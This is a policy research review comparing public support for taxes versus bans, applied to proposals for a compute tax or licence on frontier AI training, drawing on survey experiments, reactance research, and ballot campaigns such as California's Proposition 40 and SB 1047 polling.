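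Support for the full tax over no policy was 54 per cent when the researchers called it a "tax" and 35 per cent when they called it an "additional payment". Some earlier studies had found the opposite, that the word "tax" puts people off. Only 20 participants voted on the tax without the label, so the difference could easily reflect who happened to be in that group. It is too weak a basis for expecting a "compute tax" to be more popular than a "compute charge".

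*How Much Liberty Should We Have* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Kataria, 2024), a Swedish survey, also found that both citizens and experts (academics and civil servants) were more supportive of instruments that restricted liberty less. Even so, around 20 per cent of each group supported very intrusive measures, such as non-tradable personal quotas for air travel and unhealthy food. The experts were much more willing than citizens to accept restrictions on liberty, and they viewed taxes more favourably. Experts who design a compute tax or a training licence may therefore overestimate how readily the public will accept either. But the quotas in the survey would limit respondents' own eating and flying, while a compute quota would apply to companies.

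Citizens and experts in Sweden supported regulating harm to a person's own health more than harm to the climate. German participants supported limits on sugar more than limits on traffic. Frontier AI training is closer to climate change than to personal health, because the people who run it impose the risk on others.

### Who people think will pay

Participants in Cherry and colleagues' experiment voted on taxes and limits separately, so they never had to choose between them. They knew both would work equally well and leave them with the same earnings, whereas the German participants thought bans would work better. A large American survey falls between these two studies because it fixed how well each measure would work but not what it would cost.

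Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, surveyed 1,817 Americans in spring 2023 about four ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions from power plants by 20 per cent. These were a limit on each plant's emission rate (a standard), a tax on the plants' emissions, a tax on the electricity consumers buy, and a cap-and-trade system, in which plants buy and sell a fixed number of pollution permits. The researchers excluded people who twice failed to match the measures to their descriptions.

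Standards were the most popular option, and about half of respondents ranked them first. Support was 14 per cent for the tax on consumers, 27 per cent for the tax on power plants, and higher still, but below 40 per cent, for standards. The gap between the two taxes was much larger than the gap between the plant tax and standards.

Seventy per cent of respondents said that electricity bills had influenced their rankings, more than cited any other consideration. On average, they expected standards to raise bills less than taxes would. Jiang and colleagues also surveyed environmental economists, who expected the reverse because a tax lets the plants that can cut emissions most cheaply make more of the cuts. In the laboratory market, where neither cost nor effectiveness gave people a reason to prefer limits, limits were no more popular overall than taxes. Together, the three experiments suggest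 that people prefer bans largely because of what they expect bans to do and to cost, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this.

A compute tax would be more like the tax on power plants than the tax on consumers, so public support for it might initially be not far below support for a licence. Opponents could reduce that support by pointing out that companies pass costs on to customers. Jiang and colleagues showed some respondents, chosen at random, a three-minute video explaining that a tax on firms can raise prices as much as a tax on their customers. The video cut the gap in support between the two taxes from 13 points to 2, partly by making the tax on power plants less popular. It also reduced support for standards, perhaps because viewers realised that any rule that raises a company's costs may raise its prices. Opponents could therefore use the same argument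 against a licence.

Who pays also affects how strict a policy people will accept. On average, respondents wanted a 13 per cent cut in emissions under standards, a slightly smaller one under a tax on plants, and only 1 to 2 per cent under a tax on consumers. People might similarly accept a steep tax on training if companies appear to pay it, but only a low tax on tokens, which they would see on their own bills.

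In Alesina and Passarelli's model in *Regulation versus Taxation* (2013), a majority votes on a limit, a proportional quota or a tax to reduce a harmful activity. The majority tends to choose a level that is too restrictive when a small part of the population does most of the activity. Frontier training is an extreme case, since only a handful of companies do it. But the prediction applies to all three instruments, so it gives no reason to expect voters to prefer a cap to a tax. This tendency would also be weaker among voters who use AI every day and expect to benefit from better models.

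### Whether people think the measure will work

The German experiment directly tested whether information about effectiveness changes people's choices. Before seeing the lists, one group read that, according to a study, a €2 toll could reduce city traffic by about 20 per cent. Another group read the same text with a figure of 10 per cent. Both groups also read equivalent figures for the effect of a 10-cent charge on purchases of sugary drinks.

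Giving respondents the 20 per cent figure reduced the share who chose the ban at every price by 4 to 5 points on all four lists, although the evidence was weaker for the sugar cap. Most of the change came from people choosing the charge when it was low and the ban when it was high. The share who chose the charge at every price barely changed. The 10 per cent figure had a clear effect only on the list for the number-plate ban. People therefore seem to respond to the size of the expected effect, but the information was not nearly enough to overcome the ban's large lead for sugar.

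Supporters of a compute tax can't cite a comparable figure, because no government is known to have taxed training computation. They would also have to persuade people that the tax would change the behaviour of very rich companies. The German respondents doubted that even a €10 toll would deter drivers, and they might be more sceptical that a tax would deter companies that already spend billions on computing. A high rate could help, as it did for the sugar charge, especially since most respondents would not expect to pay it. But people who depend on AI at work might see better models the way drivers see access to the city centre, and turn against the tax as it rises.

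A licence or ban may seem more certain to work than a tax because it can stop a training run, though respondents might doubt that officials would recognise a dangerous model or that developers in other countries would stop. The German experiment avoided the doubt about foreign competition, because a city can control its own streets and a country can regulate the drinks in its shops.

### Fairness

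Bans have no direct price, so they do not make poorer people give up something that richer people can still afford. The researchers told another group of Germans that a toll can burden low-income households more. This reduced the share who always chose the toll by 7 percentage points when the alternative was the number-plate ban and by 3 points when it was the car-free centre. The information did not lower their rating of the toll's fairness, but it raised their rating of the number-plate ban's fairness. Similar information about the sugar charge did not significantly reduce the share who always chose the charge. Andor and colleagues attribute this to a belief that people can do without soft drinks.

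In the American survey, 55 per cent of respondents said fairness had influenced their ranking and 40 per cent mentioned inequality. They expected a consumer tax to increase inequality the most and standards to increase it less than either tax.

This objection is weaker for a tax on AI companies, unless people expect higher prices, because few voters are likely to worry about whether a large laboratory can pay. But they could object that the tax is unfair to smaller developers, since a university team or a start-up might have to abandon a training run that a richer rival could afford. A licence can have the same effect if applying for it requires many lawyers and safety specialists. An exemption for smaller runs would protect most small developers under either policy.

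The Center for Shared AI Prosperity's survey suggests that people may also think it fair for those who create a risk to pay for it. That is an advantage for a tax, but fines or liability for damage would also make companies pay.

### Trust in how governments spend the money

A carbon tax raises the price of fuel, and many proposals would return the revenue to households or spend it on a stated purpose. Jiang and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that these uses increase support for the tax, especially when the government makes the payments easy to notice. However, Mildenberger and colleagues (2022), cited by Andor and colleagues, found that rebates in existing carbon tax programmes had only a limited effect on public support. The findings may differ because survey respondents have just read about the payment, while real taxpayers may not notice it or connect it with the tax.

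The laboratory votes suggest that refunds do not remove opposition to a tax, even when people can rely on getting them. Cherry and colleagues returned all the tax revenue to the participants, who did not have to trust a government to do so, but the full tax still failed to win a majority over no policy. The participants may have focused more on the 12 tokens they would pay on each unit than on the equal share of the revenue they would get back.

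The American survey did not tell respondents how the government would use the revenue from either tax. Only about 1 in 10 said that government revenue had influenced their ranking. The result is therefore a fair guide to support for a tax with no stated use for its revenue, but standards might have led by less if the revenue had gone to something popular, such as a rebate.

A carbon rebate gives households back money they have already paid in higher prices, and some will receive less than they paid. A dividend from a compute tax on AI companies would look more like a gain, because most people would not see themselves as paying the tax. This may be one reason the tax on AI companies was so popular in the Data for Progress poll. If people learned that they were also paying through higher prices, the dividend might look more like a refund.

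A training licence raises little money, so it avoids the question of how to spend the revenue. But it requires people to trust officials to judge which training runs are safe. Someone who distrusts the government's spending may distrust its technical judgement too, and none of these experiments compares the two kinds of trust.

### Paying for permission to do harm

Some people object to taxing harm because a tax, unlike a ban, seems to sell permission to cause it. If a company pays a tax and trains a dangerous model, the government has also made money from the danger.

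Supporters of taxes reply that most harmful activities are already legal and free, so a tax adds a penalty where none existed. A high enough tax can also prevent as much harm as a limit. This reply is stronger for traffic, where harm depends on the total number of cars and one more trip makes little difference, than for a single training run that could cause a catastrophe, because tax revenue might never be enough to compensate the victims.

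Andor and colleagues tested whether people's moral outlook affects their choice between charges and bans. They used a questionnaire that measures how far people care about everyone's welfare equally and how willing they are to harm some people for the greater good. They thought people who judge actions by their consequences might prefer charges, and people who judge them by moral rules might prefer bans. Respondents were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely to refuse the choice for each additional point for equal concern on a seven-point scale, but only about 1 percentage point more likely to choose the charge at every price for each additional point for accepting harm. Moral outlook therefore had little effect on the choice, but the questionnaire had no question about whether it is wrong to pay for permission to cause harm.

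The American results on pollution permits are more relevant, because respondents read that each permit would give a company the right to emit one ton of pollution, which is almost exactly what people who hold the moral objection condemn. Permits were still more popular than the consumer tax, and the emissions cuts respondents wanted under permits and under standards were statistically indistinguishable. If many people held the moral objection strongly, permits should have been the least popular measure. The objection therefore does not seem to be a main cause of opposition to pricing, at least for power plants.

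The objection may be stronger for frontier AI. Most people accept some pollution from generating electricity, but most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted proof that AI smarter than humans can be controlled before companies build it. Someone who believes that no company has the right to risk losing control would probably reject a compute tax, however high, and would accept a licence only if officials could refuse to grant one.

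## Psychological reactance to taxes and prohibitions

People who lose a freedom they value often become angry and try to get it back. Psychologists call this response reactance, and both bans and taxes can provoke it. People tend to be angrier about a planned government measure than about the same measure once it is in force. Most people don't train frontier models, so limits on training should provoke little reactance among the public unless they make familiar AI products more expensive or remove them. Developers would lose both freedom and money, so it is hard to tell which loss they are objecting to.

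### How a threatened freedom leads to resistance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed reactance theory in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) describes reactance as a sequence of four steps. In the first, a person believes they are free to do something, whether they have done it before, can do it now or might do it later. They must know about this freedom and feel capable of using it. In the second, something threatens the freedom by limiting it, or eliminates it, as an outright ban does.

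The third step is reactance, which is stronger when the threat is more severe. Brehm also expected it to be stronger when nothing else meets the same need. For example, taking away one dish would matter most to a hungry person with no other food. Few researchers have tested this prediction.

In the fourth step, the person tries to restore the freedom. They may defy the rule, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. In one study, college students drank more after a rise in the legal drinking age from 18 to 21 made them under age. People may also encourage others to break the rule, want the forbidden thing more, or turn on whoever imposed the restriction. If none of this works, they may give up and feel defeated. Anger can therefore disappear without the person coming to approve of the rule.

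People can feel reactance when someone else's freedom is threatened, though their bodies respond more slowly than to a threat to their own. Rosenberg and Siegel found in 2021 that a controlling message provoked the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, it provoked no more reactance than a supportive message did.

### How psychologists measure reactance

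State reactance is the reactance someone feels at a particular moment. Brehm thought nobody could measure it directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from its effects, such as defiance. In 2005 Dillard and Shen compared several ways of describing it and found most support for a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Researchers usually measure the anger with four questions, but they disagree about how to measure the thoughts, which trained coders or the participants can rate. The later Salzburg State Reactance Scale has ten questions about emotions, negative attitudes and aggressive intentions.

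Trait reactance, by contrast, is a lasting tendency. One early questionnaire includes the statement "I react strongly to duties and regulations", and the 14-item Hong scale includes "I find contradicting others stimulating". In a study of messages about Covid vaccination, describing it as mandatory instead of voluntary increased state reactance only among people with high trait scores. But Rosenberg and colleagues report doubts about whether these questionnaires measure a stable trait. Critics say they explain little and may measure only emotion. A weak questionnaire could therefore partly explain why the German experiment on tolls and sugar found only a weak link between trait reactance and the choice of a charge or a ban.

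Another problem is that questions about policies may measure calm opposition as well as reactance. *Message framing to inform cancer prevention pricing interventions*, an experiment in the United Kingdom and the United States, measured reactance to messages about making alcohol, sugary drinks and cigarettes more expensive. One of the six statements it used was "The product mentioned is legal, so the government should stop interfering with it." Someone could calmly agree with that on political principle or because they buy the product.

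### Anger before and after a measure takes effect

*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports an analysis of survey data on 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants. Reactance was stronger to planned policies than to policies already in force.

The survey data included nearly 50,000 answers from the European Union in 2005 and 2006, when several countries were banning smoking in indoor workplaces. According to the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025), opposition was stronger in countries that planned a ban for the coming year. Opposition then dropped considerably in places such as Belgium and Scotland, which were introducing bans at the time. Becker (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, mentions similar survey evidence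 on American seat-belt laws and Dutch speed limits.

In one experiment, researchers asked 719 people to imagine a 30 per cent tax increase on cars, alcohol or meat, and told them either that it was coming or that it was already in place. For all three products, participants were significantly angrier with the government when the tax was still to come. British and German participants responded in the same way to vaccine mandates and speed limits.

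Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to what people pay attention to. Before a measure starts, people think about what they will lose, including freedom, habits and comfort. Once it is in place, they think more about what society gains. Six hundred participants imagined a ban on commuting by car, and those who read that it was still to come reported greater personal losses and paid less attention to its benefits. In a final experiment with 622 people, those told that such a ban would improve health, cut emissions and make the public safer were less angry than those given no reason for it. Few real governments would announce a ban without giving a reason, so the explanation may matter less in an actual debate.

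The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody lived under the policies. Participants who read that a tax had been in place for a year may have inferred that it was working, since it had survived, or that there was no longer any point in being angry. The surveys avoid this problem, but they covered smoking, seat belts and speeding, so the evidence that anger at a tax fades comes entirely from imagined taxes. The experiments are also better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size in real life.

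Certainty may matter as much as time. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* describes two studies in which some participants were told that a restriction on their freedom would definitely take effect. Compared with a control group, they viewed the restriction more favourably and placed less value on the freedom they would lose. Participants who thought the same restriction might not happen reacted against it. If the same is true of laws, people may begin to accept a law once it is certain to pass, before they have any experience of it, and would resist it most while Congress is still debating it.

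Opposition does not always fade. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* reports that support for compulsory vaccination fell between two waves of a pandemic survey, even though public trust stayed high and two-thirds of respondents still supported voluntary vaccination. *Scoping review of public attitudes to government active travel interventions* reports that British drivers may turn against measures to promote walking and cycling at any stage, and that in Outer London, views hostile to cycling became more common after the new infrastructure was built. Drivers who blame a cycle lane for slow traffic are reminded of the loss every morning, whereas many smokers may have got used to going outside.

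### Defiance and resentment in the field

The best-known field study of reactance is *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975). It examined a ban on the sale, possession and use of phosphate detergents, which Miami's county introduced on 1 January 1972 to reduce water pollution. The study compared 76 women in Miami with 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal, using interviews held seven to nine weeks after the ban began. All were white, English-speaking, middle-income mothers who had mainly used phosphate brands over the previous six months.

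The Miami women rated phosphate detergents more highly than the Tampa women did, with an average of about 8.6 on an 11-point scale, compared with 8.0. They were also less convinced that the government should play an important role in protecting water and that the law should restrict phosphates, though on average they still slightly agreed with both statements.

Mazis had no ratings from before the ban, so the two cities may already have differed. He also acknowledged that the old detergent might have seemed better simply because the new ones cleaned less well. He therefore relied more on a comparison within Miami. One large manufacturer had quickly removed the phosphates from all its brands, so its customers could keep buying a familiar name. Other manufacturers took months, and their customers had to switch brands.

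| | Had to switch brands (44 women) | Kept their brand (23 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of phosphate-free detergent | 6.95 | 7.91 |
| Average rating of phosphate detergent | 8.64 | 8.66 |
| Used more detergent per wash than before | 32% | 4% |
| Thought phosphate-free washing cost more | 71% | 30% |

Both groups had lost phosphates, but the women who also lost their usual brand rated the replacement lower than the other women did. They did not rate the banned product any higher. Mazis attributes the gap to reactance because women's ratings of the phosphate-free brands did not differ significantly. But that comparison involved few women, and some switchers may have bought a worse or more expensive detergent. Other Miami residents smuggled in phosphate detergent from neighbouring counties or had stocked up before the ban, but they may already have been unusually fond of it.

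Evidence of open defiance is more recent. *When Consumption Regulations Backfire* (2020) reports that conservatives used their mobile phones more in cars after a law banned it, while liberals did not. In a laboratory experiment, conservatives were also more likely than liberals to buy unhealthy food after seeing government regulations or warnings. But strict rules don't always backfire. In the parking-garage experiment in *Littering as a Function of Prior Litter*, signs reduced littering overall, and a friendly appeal worked no better than a warning that littering was illegal and carried a $10 fine.

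### When enforcement weakens willing cooperation

Some people who would do something voluntarily become less willing when the government requires it, which economists call control aversion. Schmelz (2020), in *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, asked 4,799 Germans how far they would agree to take five precautions if the government strongly recommended them, or if it made them compulsory and checked compliance. Enforcement lowered agreement among 25 per cent of respondents for travel limits and 40 per cent for a contact-tracing app. It raised agreement among 12 per cent for the app and 28 per cent for masks.

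The share who fully agreed to use the app fell from 36 per cent if it was voluntary to 18 per cent if it was compulsory. Germany later launched a voluntary app, and within six weeks downloads equalled about 37 per cent of compatible phones, which suggests the answers about voluntary use were realistic.

Climate measures provoked even more control aversion. In *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, Schmelz and Bowles (2026) surveyed 3,306 Germans and found that 63 per cent would agree to keep their living room at no more than 21°C if this was voluntary, but only 25 per cent if it was enforced. For all five climate measures they studied, the best predictor of control aversion was the belief that enforcement "restricts my freedom". Limits on short-haul flights had the fewest respondents who held this belief and the fewest who were control-averse. Limits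 on meat and room temperature, which affect people's bodies and homes, provoked strong resistance even among people who thought the limits would work.

For other measures, belief in effectiveness made a large difference. Among people convinced that masks and travel limits worked, average agreement was higher under enforcement. But Schmelz and Bowles warn that people's attitudes to a measure could instead shape their beliefs about whether it works. A keen driver, for example, may find it convenient to believe that banning cars does nothing for the climate.

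Schmelz suggests that citizens may be control-averse because they see enforcement as a threat to their autonomy or a sign that the government does not trust them, or because it relieves them of the need to think about what is right. Germans who distrusted their government were more control-averse, but so were those who thought most people could be trusted, perhaps because they saw less need for enforcement.

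Schmelz and Bowles found no evidence that two years of Covid rules made people less control-averse, which seems to contradict the idea that reactance fades. But the two research teams measured different things. Anger with the government may fade while people still prefer voluntary measures to enforced ones. The app was also voluntary, so Germans never got used to a compulsory one. Schmelz's earlier survey does suggest that very long exposure matters. Older East Germans, who had lived under a communist government, were less averse to four of the five enforced Covid measures than West Germans of the same generation, although the two groups also differ in many other ways.

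Enforcement can work despite control aversion. According to *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process*, people may obey a rule they dislike but stay angry with the government. That anger may affect other behaviour. Using surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that reactance to vaccine mandates could lower people's intention to get a flu vaccination or follow other Covid precautions.

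### Taxes compared with bans

Brehm's theory suggests that a ban should provoke more reactance than a tax, because a ban eliminates a freedom while a tax only limits it. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* similarly argues that vaccine mandates and passports are more likely to provoke reactance because they directly control what people can do.

Taxes can still make people angry. In the experiment by Granulo and colleagues, participants were angry enough about a 30 per cent tax increase that its timing made a measurable difference. *Turning Restriction Into Change* notes that environmental taxes can also backfire when people see them as restricting their freedom, and gives the rejection of planned road-pricing schemes as an example.

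None of these studies measured people's anger at both a tax and an equally effective ban on the same activity, so they don't show which instrument provokes more reactance. Granulo and colleagues tested taxes on some activities and bans on others, and Andor and colleagues measured people's general reactance instead of their anger at each policy.

Whether taxes provoke less reactance than bans probably also depends on the tax rate and on who has to pay. A tax that triples the price of something takes away the freedom of anyone who can no longer afford it, while richer people barely notice. A ban with generous exemptions may affect almost nobody. Taxes are therefore most likely to provoke less reactance when a modest tax is compared with a strict ban, but a modest tax on compute would do little to slow AI.

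### What AI users would lose

None of these studies measured reactance to a rule on AI, so the theory can only suggest where to expect it. Very few people have trained a frontier model or could do so. A training licence, cap or moratorium would therefore not take away any freedom that most of the public believe they have.

The public might lose access to better models in future, but people have to know about a freedom before they can miss it. Losing a model that nobody has trained is abstract, and the loss would feel more real if a company had already demonstrated the model and promised a release date. People might also feel reactance on behalf of developers, but probably more for a university team or a hobbyist than for a large laboratory, because Americans have little trust in AI companies.

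Ending access to a chatbot that people already use could provoke reactance. *Rebels for a reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) argues that reactance is goal-directed, and a programmer or student who relies on a chatbot for their work would have a clear goal to defend. Reactance might be weaker if a similar product were available. The Miami study suggests that a familiar name could also weaken it. If a regulator made a company replace the model behind its chatbot, users who kept the same product might resent the change less than users who had to move to a competitor.

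A token tax would fall between these cases. People could keep using AI, but each bill would remind them of the tax, much as slow traffic may remind drivers of a cycle lane.

Checks on individuals would probably provoke more reactance than checks on data centres. In the first German survey, control aversion was most common for the contact-tracing app, and Schmelz suggests this may be because the app intrudes on privacy. Licensing a few companies would not intrude on people's privacy, but a tax or limit on chips would if officials had to inspect home computers to enforce it or if users had to prove their identity.

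Rosenberg and Siegel found that people who feel uncertain resent control less, so alarm about AI might make people more tolerant of restrictions. But their participants read controlling or supportive scenarios, and frightened people may respond differently to a law that takes away a tool they use every day.

### Reactance or self-interest among developers

Developers meet all of Brehm's conditions for reactance. They know they are free to train large models, they are able to do it, and they value it highly. But a company that cared only about profits would oppose the same rules, so a developer's opposition alone is not evidence of reactance. A company also has no feelings of its own. Its executives and staff may be angry, but they may set their anger aside when deciding what the company should support.

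The two motives are hard to separate even in ordinary people. *We're all in this together* links reactance against Covid rules to financial hardship. *Minority Influence and Degrowth-Oriented Pro-environmental Conflict* quotes an interviewee who objected to both the obligation and the cost of an environmental policy, and was angry "because it obliges us, and we don't necessarily have the means".

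Researchers can partly separate reactance from dislike of the sacrifice itself by holding the sacrifice constant and changing only who decides on it. In Schmelz's surveys, a person who gives up driving in the city centre makes much the same sacrifice whether the rule is voluntary or enforced, so the inconvenience cannot easily explain why agreement falls under enforcement. It may explain part of the fall, because a volunteer can still choose to drive on a rainy day.

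Self-interest also doesn't explain why participants in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* liked a restriction better when it was sure to happen than when it might not, since a certain restriction burdens people at least as much as an uncertain one. Nor does it explain why someone would skip a flu vaccination because of a Covid mandate, which gains them nothing, or why a driver would use the phone more after a ban, which adds a risk of punishment.

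Researchers could run similar tests with AI developers. They could ask executives about a safety test that their company already carries out voluntarily, and then about the same test as a legal duty. If support fell, reactance would be one explanation. Executives might also object because a legal duty would remove the financially valuable option of dropping the test when a competitor pulls ahead. Researchers could also compare a tax with a licence that would cost the company the same amount. Self-interest would give executives no reason to prefer either, whereas reactance should make them prefer the tax. The costs would be difficult to equalise in practice, because a licence brings delay and disclosure that are hard to price.

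Enforcement might also make developers more willing to cooperate. Many people will contribute to a common good as long as they believe others will too, and Schmelz and Bowles had expected such people to welcome enforcement because it stops others from taking advantage of them. Only a minority of Germans responded this way. Companies have a much stronger reason to welcome enforcement, since a laboratory that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors, while a citizen who wears a mask alone loses very little. A laboratory might therefore reject a voluntary limit on training but accept the same limit as law, if it expected the law to bind its competitors too.

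## How stated support fares in campaigns and votes

California's proposed tax on billionaires had 52 per cent support in a March 2026 poll but lost in November with about 47 per cent of the vote. Majority support in a poll can fail to produce a law because the support is weak, opponents had not yet made their case when the poll was taken, or few people vote based on the issue. No electorate is known to have voted on a tax or licence for frontier training, so the evidence comes from petitions about automation, votes on other taxes and exit polls about data centres.

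### From an opinion to a signature

Signing a petition takes more effort than answering a survey question. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) studied both support for political intervention and willingness to sign a petition, in a survey experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Among respondents who read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 per cent said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions. Many of these opinions rested on little knowledge, as only about a quarter of respondents knew that chatbots work by predicting patterns.

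The researchers randomly assigned the other respondents to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue. They then gave their views on policy and chose either a petition that made the same case as one of the speeches or no petition.

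| Speech | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The speeches moved opinions in the expected directions, but none made people more willing to act. The balanced speech convinced more people that politicians should do something, but it also reduced the number willing to ask politicians to act. Most of this drop came from people who had no clear view beforehand of AI's effect on jobs. Hearing about an uncertain future may have given them a reason to wait.

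The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is broader than this result, because the pessimistic speech did not reduce willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced speeches had a statistically significant effect only in the United States, where each lowered willingness by about 5 points. Among respondents over 65, the pessimistic speech raised willingness by almost 7 points. That could matter in elections because older people vote more, but the researchers examined a dozen such groups, and one or two would probably stand out by chance.

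In the survey, about 43 per cent of the whole sample chose a petition they said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent signed one, or roughly one in 15 of those who had said they were willing. Some of the drop may be due to the survey's design, because the polling company allowed the link to Change.org only at the end. Of those who signed, 52 per cent chose the balanced petition, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues could not match these signatures to the speeches, so their finding that messages discourage action is about what people said they would do.

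The changes in opinion did not last either. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on policy preferences. A real campaign repeats its message for months, so its effects might last longer than those of one speech.

These speeches were about jobs, and respondents read them before AI had become a major subject of American campaigns. Warnings about catastrophe might move people more. Of the policies offered, a tax on firms that use robots was the closest to a compute tax, and people who read the pessimistic speech were more likely to choose it than people who read the optimistic one. The optimistic speech also reduced demand for intervention and the share of people willing to sign the petition for protecting workers, so an industry campaign could benefit from a hopeful message even if it didn't make people like AI.

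### Two descriptions of one California bill

Support can also depend on who describes the policy. The best-known AI example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety plans and penalized them for serious failures. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favoured regulation, polled Californians on the bill. It told respondents that the bill would require companies developing advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it.

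The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it in a poll as creating a new state agency to determine how companies may develop AI models. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out the orders of state bureaucrats, and that some people feared companies would take jobs and investment out of California. Given this description, 28 per cent of respondents supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

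The 31-point gap in support is wider than the 19-point range (59 to 78 per cent) that the institute later found across its own questions on federal oversight. The Chamber's wording was more misleading, since few small start-ups could have afforded a training run large enough to fall under the bill, but the institute mentioned no cost. Voters in a campaign would hear both descriptions, and probably the Chamber's more often if the industry had more money to spend. A training licence would be especially easy to describe in the Chamber's terms, because it really would require companies to wait for an official's decision.

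Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 despite the majority support in the institute's poll. A year later he signed the milder transparency law that is now in force.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the wealth of Californians worth more than $1 billion, excluding real estate and some retirement assets. About 200 people would have paid it, according to KTVU's *Prop. 40, California's 'billionaire tax' fails at the ballot box*. Supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, and CBS News reports that 90 per cent of the money would have gone to healthcare. Like the AI taxes that poll well, the measure would have taxed a few very rich payers for a popular purpose.

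Polls found 52 per cent support for California's Proposition 40, a billionaire tax, in March 2026 and 48 per cent in August. Voters rejected it on 3 November by 52.8 per cent to 47.2, based on the count when the Associated Press called the result, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

Opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax outspent supporters by about ten to one. The union-led campaign for the tax raised $33.5 million, while a committee against it raised more than $333 million, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million. In the last weeks, the opposition spent $1 million a day.

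Support for the tax on election day was within a point of the August poll, so opponents' spending may not explain the defeat. The campaign's final months seem to have kept the tax from winning over undecided voters more than they turned its supporters against it. The earlier fall of four points is small enough that sampling error could account for much of it. Spending also did not guarantee success. Wealthy opponents of the tax funded two competing measures, and voters rejected one of them, Proposition 41, by nearly 55 per cent.

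Opponents' argument that billionaires could leave worked without much advertising. Brin and others moved out of California before the vote, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he would probably leave if the tax passed. A Stanford University study described by CBS News estimated that departures had already put about $540 billion, or 30 per cent, of the state's billionaire wealth beyond the tax's reach. It estimated likely revenue at about $30 billion instead of $100 billion. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz still backed the tax, pointing out that California had attracted more venture funding since supporters proposed it.

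The tax also divided people who usually agree about taxing the rich. The California Democratic Party supported it, but Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union, Planned Parenthood and the California Medical Association opposed it. Newsom objected partly because the money would go to healthcare and not to other needs. Promising the revenue to one popular cause can leave out groups whose endorsement the campaign needs.

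The defeat is more telling because the electorate was so favourable. Democrats did well across the country, and Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press that he did not expect such a good Democratic electorate again soon. A failed tax campaign can also leave its supporters worse off than if they had not campaigned. The same voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which forbids future state taxes on people's financial assets unless another ballot measure reverses it. CalMatters reports that the union had planned to try again in 2028.

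Other taxes on the rich passed on the same day. WFTV reports that Washington state upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for higher incomes, and Californians indefinitely extended an existing increase on incomes above $371,000. All three measures tax income, which is a familiar kind of tax, and voters in Washington and California were keeping taxes that were already law. Voters may have disliked Proposition 40 more because of its unfamiliar form and the threat of departures than because they sympathized with billionaires.

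### Carbon taxes in Washington state

Washington State voters have twice rejected a price on carbon emissions. In 2016, Initiative 732, which would have taxed carbon and used most of the revenue to cut other taxes, received about 41 per cent of the vote. Initiative 1631, which would have charged a fee and spent the money on clean energy and other environmental projects, received about 43 per cent in 2018.

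The 2018 measure was in a much stronger position a month before the vote. An October poll by Elway for the news site Crosscut found about half of voters in favour and 36 per cent against. Even if every undecided voter opposed the fee, some supporters would also have had to change sides or stay at home for it to lose. The campaign against it, funded mostly by oil companies, cost more than $30 million and warned of higher fuel and energy bills.

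Drivers could easily believe that warning, since they buy fuel every week. The defeat of both measures also suggests that refunds and popular spending are not reliably enough to pass a tax whose cost people expect to bear themselves. Proposition 40 lost even though almost no voter would have paid its tax.

### Prospects for a tax on AI companies

An AI tax would start with more support than either Proposition 40 or Initiative 1631 did. Data for Progress found between 59 and 74 per cent support for taxing AI companies, depending on how the revenue would be used. If such a tax lost five to seven points, as those measures did between an early poll and the vote, it would still pass with 52 to 69 per cent.

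That calculation probably overstates how well the tax would do. The Californians and Washingtonians in those polls were considering a specific proposal with organised opponents. Few Americans have heard a sustained case against taxing AI companies, so support has more room to fall. The two polls on SB 1047 show how much results can change when an opponent writes the question.

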